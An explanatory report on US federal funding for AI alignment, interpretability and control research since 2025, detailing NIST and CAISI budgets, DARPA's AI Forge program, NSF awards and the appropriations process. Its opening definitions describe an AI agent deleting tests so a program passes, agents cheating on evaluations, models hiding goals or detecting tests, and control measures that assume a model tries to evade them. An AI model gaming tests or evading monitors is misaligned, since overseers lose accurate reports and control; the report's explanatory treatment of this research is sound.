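# US federal research funding for AI alignment and interpretability since 2025

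## The terms, the agencies and how federal research money moves

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. The US government funds some of this research, as well as some work on interpretability, the study of why an AI model behaves as it does. The money moves mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The federal budget has no single account for alignment, and the relevant projects are described in terms of safety, security, trustworthiness or assurance, depending on the agency and the year. Any estimate of total spending therefore depends on which projects are counted. It also depends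 on whether "funding" means money that the president has requested, that Congress has authorized or appropriated, or that an agency has awarded or paid out.

### What counts as alignment research

Misalignment is a gap between the goals an AI system acts on and the goals its developers meant it to have. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The agent pursued a clean test result instead of the working program the programmer wanted. The damage in a small case like this is easy to spot, but alignment researchers worry more about systems capable enough to hide such a gap, or to act on it where nobody is checking.

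Interpretability is relevant to alignment because nobody writes a modern AI model's behavior line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and reading them directly explains very little. Researchers instead look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept or a step of reasoning, then alter a pattern to see whether the model's behavior changes. The same methods also have uses unrelated to alignment. For example, a hospital may want to know why a model flagged a scan.

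AI control means techniques for keeping an AI system within set limits even if it cannot be trusted. A company might cut a model's internet access, have a second, more trusted model check each action, and require a person to approve anything risky. Researchers test such measures by assuming the model is trying to get around them. DARPA uses "control" more broadly, for any method of making AI carry out human intent. A DARPA project on control may therefore be ordinary alignment research or have little to do with untrustworthy models.

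Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working as intended while someone attacks it, for example by planting hidden instructions in a web page that the system will read. A robust system can still be misaligned, since it may resist every attack while pursuing the wrong goal. AI assurance is broader than any of these, and means evidence that a system will perform reliably and safely in its intended use. For a drone's navigation software, that evidence may cover how it handles fog and faulty sensors.

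Some projects are easy to classify as alignment research or not. A university team that trains a language model to pursue a concealed goal, then tests whether auditors can detect the goal from the model's internal activity, is doing alignment research by any reasonable definition. NIST reported that a team it led built an AI model that identifies safe evacuation routes through a single-story floor plan during a fire. This is AI research about safety, but it isn't alignment research because the team is not studying whether the model has the wrong goals.

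A post on the research blog of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) covers AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a subject that is harder to classify. An agent that exploits a loophole in a test has done something its evaluators did not want, which is misalignment on a small scale. But evaluators have a more practical reason to study cheating, since it makes their scores worthless, and they can often fix the problem by closing the loophole without changing the agent. Much of what federal agencies fund is similarly borderline, so any total for alignment spending depends heavily on whether such projects are counted.

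### The agencies

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards and has no general power to regulate AI companies. It spends much of its research money on its own scientists. NIST's AI center was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has had a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI.

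DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, has no laboratories of its own. Its program managers, who usually stay a few years, each set a technical goal and pay companies and universities to reach it. NSF is an independent agency that funds basic research, mostly at universities, and relies on outside scientists to review proposals.

The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, which do work ranging from particle physics to nuclear weapons and hold some of the world's largest supercomputers. President Trump signed an executive order establishing the Genesis Mission, the department's program to speed up scientific research with AI (Collins, 2025, *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*).

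NSF publishes a title, an abstract and an amount for each grant. NIST researchers' salaries do not appear in any such list, and public records of DARPA contracts often include only a short description. Alignment work at NSF is therefore the easiest for outsiders to find, but NSF does not necessarily fund the most.

### One grant, from request to payment

The federal fiscal year begins in October and is numbered for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 through September 2026. The following example shows what can happen to money on its way to researchers, using an invented program and invented sums. In it, the university team with the concealed-goal experiment hopes for an NSF grant.

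Congress first passes an authorization, a law in which it permits a program and suggests how much to spend on it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now codified as *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, is one such law. It gave NIST and NSF duties in AI research, but the money had to come from other laws each year. In the example, Congress authorizes $50 million a year for an NSF program on hidden goals in AI, but NSF does not yet have any of that money to spend.

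The president then sends Congress a budget request, due by the first Monday in February, for the year that starts in October. The request, which includes $20 million for the program, has no legal force, though reporters often write about proposed funding and cuts as if they had already taken effect.

NSF can commit money only under an appropriation, a law that permits an agency to do so. Congress divides appropriations among twelve annual bills. One bill funds both NSF and NIST, the defense bill funds DARPA, and the energy and water bill provides most of the money for the Energy Department's laboratories. NSF's bill typically gives it one very large sum for research and does not mention a program as small as this one. The detail is in report language, the text of explanatory documents that the appropriations committees publish alongside a bill. Report language does not bind an agency unless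 the law itself adopts it, but agencies usually follow it anyway because the same committees will write next year's bill.

The committees' wording affects how much an agency must spend. "No less than $12 million" sets a minimum. "Up to $12 million" sets a maximum, so an agency that spends nothing has complied. If the committees only "encourage" NSF to support the work, they haven't promised any amount. If NSF's total funding stays the same, any money set aside for this work has to come from other research.

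The White House budget office next releases the money to NSF, sometimes in installments. NSF publishes a call for proposals and sends the submissions to reviewers, which commonly takes half a year. It finds $9 million in projects it wants to support and spends the other $3 million elsewhere, as the words "up to" allow. When NSF signs the grants, it creates obligations, which are binding commitments of appropriated money.

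The concealed-goal team wins $900,000 over three years. NSF can commit the full amount at once, or commit $300,000 for the first year and make the rest depend on later appropriations. In the second case, a press release about a $900,000 award is accurate even though $600,000 is planned but not yet committed. The university draws payments as it spends, and keeps part of them for overheads such as buildings and administration. If the work starts in August, payments by the end of the fiscal year in September might total $20,000.

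Funding for the same program in the same year could therefore be accurately reported as $50 million, $20 million, $12 million or $9 million, even if the government had paid out almost nothing that year.

Research money can also be lost after Congress appropriates it. NSF normally has two fiscal years to commit its research funds, and whatever it has not committed by then expires. Congress can also cancel uncommitted money, which is called a rescission. The president can propose a rescission and, under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, withhold the funds for 45 days while Congress considers it. If the proposal arrives late enough in the fiscal year, the money expires before the 45 days are up. The Trump administration used this timing on foreign aid in August 2025, and its legality is disputed. A signed grant is safer, but an agency can still terminate it and keep what the university has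 not yet spent. DARPA can often stop funding a project without terminating an award, because it commits money to the first phase and holds options on later phases that it can decline.

### What a continuing resolution does

Congress often fails to finish its appropriations by October 1. It then usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running for weeks or months, generally at the previous year's rate. These laws normally forbid agencies to start anything new, so the hypothetical program on hidden goals would have to wait for the full bill. If Congress passes that bill in late January, NSF publishes its call for proposals in February or March and may not sign a grant until the next fiscal year. The program could therefore fund no research for a year even though nobody cut it.

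Sometimes Congress does not pass the regular bills and instead extends the previous year's funding for the whole year, as it did in March 2025 for fiscal year 2025. A full-year resolution usually lacks the detailed explanatory statement that comes with a regular bill, so agencies have more freedom to move money inside their large accounts. Officials who care about a small field such as alignment can then fund it without waiting for instructions, but those who don't can drop a project that a committee had wanted.

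If Congress passes neither a regular appropriations bill nor a continuing resolution, agencies that depend on annual funding stop most of their work. This happened from October 1 to November 12, 2025. A shutdown that long delays reviews and new awards, even if Congress then provides generous funding.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

While this funding process continued, the government changed how it described its AI work, most visibly at NIST. President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on October 30, 2023. Two days later the administration announced that NIST would set up the US AI Safety Institute. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists a wide range of tasks for the institute: standards for testing models, ways to evaluate and reduce risks, authentication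 of AI-generated content, and work on algorithmic discrimination and privacy.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave the institute a more focused mission in May 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* sets out three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, develop and spread its practices, and support the institutions working on it. The institute's planned activities included technical research and tests of advanced models for "potential and emerging risks." The goals are broad enough to cover alignment, though they do not mention it.

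President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A new order that month required officials to review what agencies had done under the old one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the new order's purpose as reversing "harmful Biden Administration AI policies" and enhancing American dominance in AI. The institute kept its name for another four months.

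On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," he said in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The center stayed within NIST and continued to test commercial models under voluntary agreements. Its new list of duties, which does not contain the word "safety," covers the security of AI systems, evaluations of American and foreign models, the state of international competition, and resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

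A smaller change matters most for alignment. Under Raimondo the institute was to look for potential and emerging risks, while under Lutnick the center was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The central worry in alignment is about systems more capable than their overseers, and in June 2025 that was still largely a forecast. The new duty closest to this worry covers backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior," but in adversaries' systems. The duties did not forbid alignment research, though, and they allowed for "collaborative research" on securing commercial AI, which could be read broadly. Within two months the White House's AI Action Plan recommended federal research on interpretability, control and robustness. The case for calling misalignment demonstrable has also become stronger since. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the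 US center for AI safety* (2026) referred to "mounting reports" of AI agents out of control.

The latest renaming came from a government-wide change of vocabulary. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires agencies to write "super intelligence," or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence." The order says AI's growing capabilities represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence," as quoted in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). In most writing about AI, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. In the order, it means anything that US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), which includes spam filters as well as frontier models.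 Trump gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

NIST had retitled its main AI page by the next day. CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October 12, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This time the mission barely changed. NIST now lists the same duties for the center as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI," except that the vaguer "NIST staff" replaces two mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

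For anyone tracing money, the order mainly changes the wording of records. Stanciuc notes that it exempts existing contracts and grants, so awards from before the autumn of 2026 can keep the old term while newer documents use the new one. A search of federal records for "artificial intelligence" alone will miss some of what agencies have funded since then.

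## What the 2025 AI Action Plan asked agencies to fund

The White House released its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick removed "safety" from the name of NIST's AI center. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations to federal agencies in the plan, on subjects ranging from data-center permits to chip exports. Only three call specifically for work on interpretability, control and robustness together. All three appear under one heading in the plan's first part, "Accelerate AI Innovation," which has 15 headings (White House, *America's AI Action Plan*, contents list).

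### The problem and the three recommendations

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (archived by AGORA, 2025) notes that nobody understands the most advanced AI systems well. Engineers can describe in general how a language model works, but they often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, which makes its behavior hard to predict. The White House was concerned that agencies have trouble using unpredictable systems in defense or anywhere else that lives are at stake. According to the plan, research breakthroughs would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains."

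Misalignment can make a system unpredictable, but so can more ordinary faults. For example, a model that sorts satellite images may fail in winter because it was trained only on summer images. The passage does not distinguish between the two cases, and it does not mention AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or deceive their overseers. The word "alignment" does not appear in the passage, though it appears elsewhere in the plan, in a recommendation that CAISI test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship."

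The White House recommended that DARPA lead a technology development program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF. It also wanted its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to prioritize fundamental advances in the same three subjects when writing the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, a multiyear guide to federal AI research. The defense, energy and homeland security departments were to organize a hackathon with CAISI, NSF and academic partners, where researchers from American universities would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities.

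Alignment researchers could also get money under the plan's next heading, on AI evaluations. There the White House asked NIST, the Energy Department, NSF and other science agencies to support the science of measuring AI models, and called for investment in places to test AI systems under realistic conditions. An agency could follow this advice by funding tests of whether models deceive users, or of how accurately models read medical scans.

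### How a plan without money can move money

The plan appropriates no money, and its passage on interpretability includes no dollar amounts. On the day the plan came out, Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan* that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did. An agency that wanted to follow a recommendation could pay for it in several ways.

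An agency can fund this research most quickly with money it already has. NSF can publish a call for interpretability proposals. DARPA's budget documents divide its money more finely than NSF's do, so a large shift from one purpose to another may need a reprogramming, which moves funds between programs within the same account. For larger amounts, the Defense Department seeks approval from congressional committees.

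An agency can also put the program in its next budget request, which can bring in new money but takes much longer. The president had already sent Congress the fiscal year 2026 request when the plan came out, so the first request that could reflect the plan was the one for fiscal year 2027. That fiscal year began in October 2026, more than 14 months after the plan's release.

The annual memo on research priorities comes between the plan and the budget request. OSTP writes it with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Past administrations usually sent it in August, when agencies were preparing their proposals for the following fiscal year, according to *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (2025) from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science associations. The memo for fiscal year 2027 "will not directly influence federal spending,"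 as the physics journalists McKenzie and Zhang (2025) cautioned in *FYI science policy briefs*, but OMB's director signs it, and OMB reviews each agency's request before Congress sees it. An official who wants $10 million for interpretability therefore has a much easier case to make if the memo mentions it, though officials who don't want to fund it can ignore the mention at little risk because the memo sets no minimum.

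### What became of each recommendation

DARPA acted on the first recommendation by setting up AI Forge, a program with NSF and CAISI to fund university research on interpretability, control and robustness. *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for researchers, quotes the recommendation in support of the program and says the agency also consulted the people who wrote the plan. By January 2026, DARPA had held a workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. The White House had attached no budget to the recommendation, so any money had to come from agencies' existing funds or later appropriations. DARPA planned to support university projects lasting up to a year, with about $750,000 to $3 million or more for each.

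The strategic plan has gone less well. OSTP began work on it before the Action Plan existed. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) records that a federal coordination office asked the public on April 29, 2025 how to rewrite the Biden administration's version, and closed the request a month later. The new plan was to cover the next three to five years of federal research. The comments could not address the Action Plan's instruction on interpretability, which came in July.

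OSTP does not appear to have published the strategic plan by December 2026. The House Science Committee's briefing paper for a January 2026 hearing on the Action Plan, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), cited no step beyond the April 2025 request for comments. In August 2026, the technology journalist Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan, probably meaning this one. The National AI Initiative Act requires an update at least every three years, and the last one came out in May 2023.

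OSTP's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) carried over strategies from the 2016 and 2019 editions and added one on international collaboration. It is still the latest edition, but agencies have little reason to follow a document that the current administration has promised to rewrite. ITIF, a technology think tank, points out in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025) that each president since Obama has changed the plan to suit the administration's priorities. ITIF wanted the new edition to adopt "unlocking AI" as its guiding goal.

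Even if OSTP publishes the plan, interpretability will compete with other research for funding under it. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that the Action Plan gave OSTP two priorities for the document: research on interpretability, control and robustness, and research toward new methods that make AI more capable. The Action Plan did not specify how to divide money between them.

It is unclear whether the hackathon has taken place. The Wilson Center's written account of the Action Plan's first year does not mention it. As of August 27, 2026, the center counted seven of the 103 recommendations as complete, 54 as partly implemented, nine as in progress and 33 as impossible to verify from public information. It found the most progress where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by publishing a document, and less where the work depended on appropriations or on several agencies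 cooperating. The hackathon needs five federal bodies to cooperate but would probably cost little compared with a research program.

Other recommendations in the plan attracted large sums more quickly. In *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*, NSF's acting head responded to the plan by promising four initiatives: new AI research institutes, a language-model project for science, facilities for testing AI, and the next phase of a program that gives researchers computing power. None was specifically about interpretability or control, although the institutes and test facilities could support some of that work.

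By the January 2026 hearing, NSF had committed $75 million to open AI models for science, with another $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia. NSF had also offered up to $100 million for laboratories that scientists can operate remotely with AI. By August, announced funding for the laboratory network had grown to $400 million, including $380 million from NSF, the Wilson Center reported. All these sums are announced totals, to be paid over several years. The committee's briefing paper linked specific sums to the plan's recommendations on AI for science, but for interpretability it only restated what the plan advised.

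### The research priorities memos for 2027 and 2028

Because no strategic plan has been published, the annual memos are the best evidence of where interpretability stands in the White House's research priorities. The heads of OMB and OSTP issued the first memo after the Action Plan, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), on September 23, 2025. It named four areas of emphasis for fundamental AI research. The third was "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems," and the fourth was adversarial robustness, resilience and security. The Action Plan's wording had reached the budget process within two months.

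The next memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), dated July 21, 2026, is 14 pages long and does not mention any of these subjects. It uses the word "control" for light, for complex engineered systems and for AI that runs scientific experiments, but never for keeping AI itself within limits.

| Subject | FY2027 memo | FY2028 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and control of AI | Third of four emphases in fundamental AI research | Not named |
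| Adversarial robustness of AI | Fourth of the four | Not named |
| Methods for evaluating AI | Listed among additional AI priorities | Not named |
| AI for science | First in a list of applied AI priorities | "A central R&D priority," through the Genesis Mission |
| Research infrastructure | A crosscutting action, outside the five budget priorities | A priority area of its own, including computing |

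Neither memo says that its lists are in order of priority, so third place in 2025 may mean nothing. The change between the two years is harder to dismiss. For fiscal year 2028, Kratsios and Vought told agencies to include their proposals for AI in science in their budget submissions. The report that came with the memo recommends that the government "fully fund and scale" the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026). A day after the memo's date, Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported the $5 billion pledge alongside Kratsios's statement that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027. When total funding shrinks, research on subjects the memo omits has to compete for money with research on subjects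 it names.

Kratsios and Vought did not explain the omission. They may have thought that AI companies already pay for interpretability, since they wrote that the Genesis Mission should avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant." But they also told agencies to favor work that industry is unlikely to do by itself. DARPA makes this case for AI Forge, arguing in its guide that the hardest problems for national security are underfunded because they have no immediate commercial payoff. An agency could therefore justify an interpretability program under the 2028 memo, perhaps as basic computer science, which Kratsios and Vought do favor. But it would have to make its own argument instead of quoting the White House, as it could have done a year earlier.

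Some of the memo's advice on how to give grants could still help alignment researchers. Kratsios and Vought want more grants that last five years or longer, with all the money committed in the first year, and more small grants that agencies decide on in under a month. The small grants might help a team studying a newly released AI model, because the model may no longer be at the frontier after the usual half-year review.

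Military research also has guidance besides the memo. In August 2026 the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) made AI and autonomy one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, along with undersea and space technology. The stated aim, a competitive advantage in using AI, is close to the Action Plan's reason for supporting interpretability, but an agency could pursue it without funding interpretability research.

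### Alignment under another name, or a tool for defense?

Supporters of the Action Plan's passage on interpretability could see it as continued support for alignment research under a different name. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, placed the call for this research "at the heart" of the plan. On another view, the White House had turned a safety subject into a way to get AI adopted, above all by the military. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, tied the passage to the difficulty of using unpredictable AI in high-stakes national security work. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary from a defense think tank, Caleb Withers welcomed a "demand signal" from national security agencies for systems they could understand and control.

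The plan's text supports the second view. Its stated reason for the research is to let the country use AI more fully, and the passage appears in a part of the plan about speeding up innovation. "At the heart" also overstates the importance of three recommendations out of 103. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, came close to the opposite judgment five days after the plan's release. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) listed interpretability among the gaps that the plan overlooked and that might need more federal involvement. That also goes too far, since the plan has a heading on the subject, but the complaint has some basis because the plan gives no budget for it.

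Research with a defense rationale can still be alignment research. A commander who wants to know whether an AI agent will follow orders in an unfamiliar situation is asking much the same question as an alignment researcher. The problems agencies choose to fund matter more than the rationale, and the problems in DARPA's guide support counting this work as alignment research. The guide discusses AI systems that learn goals their developers did not intend. It asks for ways to contain an agent that may not be trustworthy, and gives "internal misalignment" as a basic reason for that distrust. It also covers tests that fail because an agent has learned it is being tested, and looks ahead to "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems." The Action Plan passage mentions none of these problems, but it is broad enough to let DARPA include them.

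The defense rationale still affects who is likely to get money. DARPA wants research that serves national security and produces results that the people running a mission can use. A mathematician with a theory of how AI goals form during training, but no application in view, would fit better at an agency that funds basic science, most obviously NSF. But NSF did not include interpretability or control among its four promised initiatives. The 2027 memo named interpretability as fundamental research, without a military justification, and the 2028 memo omitted it. The White House's recommendation for a DARPA program did lead to one. The emphasis on defense makes some alignment researchers uneasy, but it may be part of the reason their subject kept a federal program.

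## Budget and staffing at NIST and its AI center

Congress gave NIST $1,847.1 million for fiscal year 2026, 60% more than the year before, but almost none of the increase went to NIST's own scientists. Funding for the laboratory programs, which pay for CAISI and most of NIST's other AI work, fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million of the laboratory funding on CAISI. The president requested more than twice as much for CAISI for fiscal year 2027, but Congress had not passed the appropriation by the start of December 2026.

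### Where the extra money went

NIST receives its money through three accounts. The research account pays for its laboratories, and the construction account pays for buildings. The third account funds help for manufacturers, mainly through a national network of advice centers called the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. Congress can also use the research and construction accounts for earmarks, sums that lawmakers direct to a named recipient, usually in their own state or district.

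Earmarks account for 96% of NIST's increase in 2026. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a March presentation by two NIST officials, lists $405.3 million in earmarks in the research account and $257.9 million in the construction account. NIST passes this money on to outside organizations. The projects include a cancer center at the University of Kansas and a design hub at an art college in Maryland (*NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement*). Congress also added $40.2 million for NIST's own buildings.

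The comparison with 2025 overstates the growth because Congress included no earmarks in that year's full-year continuing resolution. In fiscal year 2024, NIST received $1,460.0 million, including $303.0 million in earmarks. Laboratory funding fell from $890.5 million in 2023 (Szakal, 2025, *NIST Budget Update*) to $857.2 million in 2024, stayed at that level in 2025, and fell slightly in 2026.

| NIST funding, in millions of dollars | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 request | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | FY2027 House version |
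|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Research earmarks | 0 | 0 | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Buildings, without earmarks | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Construction earmarks | 0 | 0 | 257.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

### The cuts the president requested

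The administration had proposed much larger cuts to the laboratories. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), it requested $831.9 million in total and proposed cutting the laboratory programs by $150 million, or 17.5%. The research account would have lost 579 positions. The administration also wanted to end federal funding for the manufacturing centers. NIST planned to reduce or end work on firearm forensics, nanomaterials, computational chemistry and other subjects. It described AI as a priority that the cuts would help it pursue, but it did not request an increase for AI or anything else.

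Congress rejected most of these cuts in January 2026. The appropriations bill passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The laboratories lost less than 2% of their funding, and the manufacturing centers kept all of theirs. Congress also required agencies funded by the bill to give 45 days' notice before layoffs and to get the appropriations committees' approval before moving money out of programs it had listed.

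Three months later, the administration again proposed cutting NIST's budget. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, it requested $853.9 million, a 54% cut that consists mostly of removing the earmarks. It again proposed ending support for the manufacturing centers, and it requested $729.2 million for the laboratories. Quantum research and biotechnology would each lose about a third of their funding. AI was the only NIST program for which the administration requested an increase.

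House appropriators proposed $1,299.8 million for NIST, about $446 million more than the president requested, but the manufacturing centers and earmarks account for all of the difference. They proposed $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the president did and 14% less than in 2026. If the House version became law with the full increase for AI, NIST would have to cut its other laboratory work even more than the president proposed.

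### What CAISI received in 2026

For fiscal year 2026, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for all of NIST's research and measurement work on AI, according to the law's explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Of that sum, "up to" $10 million is for expanding NIST's AI efforts through CAISI. The full $55 million is often mistakenly described as CAISI's funding.

The rest pays for AI work elsewhere in NIST, much of it in the Information Technology Laboratory. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed that laboratory and CAISI as the two parts of its AI effort. ARI (2026) and 25 other organizations described the split correctly in an April letter that asked House appropriators for more money in 2027. They asked Congress to fund interpretability, among other kinds of NIST work, but did not suggest an amount for it.

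NIST's own accounts show AI funding slightly above the minimum. For its 2027 request, NIST reorganized its research budget by subject, which gave AI its own line, and recalculated the two previous years to match.

| NIST's AI line | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $51.0 million | $56.0 million | $73.0 million |
| Obligations | $38.2 million | $70.0 million (planned) | $73.0 million (planned) |
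| Positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Full-time equivalents | 67 | 82 (planned) | 111 (planned) |

In 2025 NIST committed only three quarters of its AI money. It probably had trouble committing the rest because Congress did not settle the year's budget until March and hundreds of employees were leaving the agency. The leftover money seems to have carried over to 2026, when NIST planned to commit $14 million more than Congress appropriated for AI that year.

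CAISI's $10 million is separate from the $10.0 million that NIST decided to put into AI work across the agency in fiscal year 2025. The Biden administration had requested an extra $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI research, testing and standards for that year (NIST 2024). Congress kept research funding flat instead, and NIST took the $10.0 million from its existing research money, as Szakal reported in June 2025. The money was presumably added to existing AI programs, since NIST's later accounts show $51.0 million for AI that year.

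### Why NIST gives CAISI's base as $11 million

NIST describes CAISI as having an "existing base" of $11 million, though the maximum in the explanatory statement is $10 million. The difference is most likely due to inflation, because the base in a federal budget request is the current year's funding plus expected increases in costs such as pay and health insurance. NIST added $947,000 for these increases to its AI line. If it credited all of that to CAISI, the base would be $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million. Adding the $16.053 million increase that NIST requested gives exactly the $27 million total for CAISI in its submission.

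NIST does not spell out this calculation. It budgeted $56 million for AI in 2026, $1 million above the minimum, and may have given the extra million to CAISI. Either way, CAISI's 2026 budget was about $10 million to $11 million.

Sources also differ on the total requested for CAISI in 2027. In their June presentation, Gates and Szakal (2026) wrote that it would grow from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. Their $17.0 million increase is the growth of the whole AI line, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million, so it includes the $947,000 for inflation. If the $11 million base already includes that $947,000, they counted it twice and $27 million is the better figure. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July 2026 hearing, also gives $27 million.

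### What the increase would pay for

NIST would spend about $11 million of the increase (separate from the base of the same size) on rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations of frontier models, aimed at "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values." NIST does not mention misalignment or interpretability in its justification. Some of the testing could still cover them, since a model that deceives its users may also be a security problem.

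The 34 new positions include five AI research scientists, five AI evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking, with most salaries between about $144,000 and $169,000. NIST assumed it would fill the posts gradually and so pay for the equivalent of 25 full-time employees in the first year.

NIST budgeted only $0.8 million of the increase for grants to outside researchers, compared with $3.0 million for research contracts and $5.1 million for new employees' pay and benefits. A university group working on alignment would therefore gain little directly from a larger CAISI, although it could use any tests and results the center published.

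NIST's target with the extra money was eight published reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 by 2029. Without the money, the target was four, rising to five. CAISI had stopped releasing its research by the autumn of 2026, so NIST will have to resume publishing to reach either target.

### Where the 2027 appropriation stands

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its bill on November 12, 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year, and announced it along with four others (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI among the fields that the money should support, but gives no figure for CAISI. The bill's text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), was still marked as a draft for the committee's use in preparing for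 a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it.

Gates and Szakal give the House's amount for each NIST account but none for CAISI. The totals indicate little about CAISI's funding, because a committee can cut the laboratories and still protect AI, or it might raise NIST's total and direct the increase to cancer centers.

Agencies began the fiscal year on a continuing resolution. The House cleared it unusually early, on September 1, and it funds the government through December 11, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). Congress had not completed the regular appropriations bills by November 30, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, said he was hearing only about another continuing resolution, lasting until February or March.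 The White House reportedly suggested an end date of March 31.

Until Congress passes a full-year bill, NIST can generally spend on CAISI only at the 2026 rate, which would make 34 new hires hard to justify. An extension to March 31 would use up half of the fiscal year. Even if Congress then approved the whole request, CAISI would have six months to advertise and fill the posts, which is too short for 34 people to complete 25 full-time years of work. It would probably carry some of the money into 2028, much as NIST appears to have done with its AI money from 2025.

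### Departures in 2025

NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025, according to Szakal. Some took early retirement or a payment to leave. Others accepted deferred resignation, which let federal employees stop working and keep their pay for several months. The total also includes probationary employees, who had been recently hired or promoted and had weaker protection against dismissal. Szakal does not give separate figures for dismissals and voluntary departures. Some of those who left voluntarily may have felt pressure to go, since the administration was proposing to eliminate hundreds of positions at the time.

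NIST's 2024 budget provided for 2,793 positions and the equivalent of 2,650 full-time employees in its research account. In 2025 the account paid for the equivalent of 2,218, or 16% fewer, although the 2024 figure may include jobs that NIST never filled. Congress refused to make the deep funding cuts, but the 2026 budget still has only 2,450 positions in the account, 343 fewer than in 2024. That reduction is well over half of the 579 positions that the president had asked to eliminate.

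Between 2025 and 2026, NIST's research account lost 225 positions, while the AI line within it gained 12. But that line covers everyone in the account who works on AI, and NIST does not list CAISI's staff separately in its budget tables.

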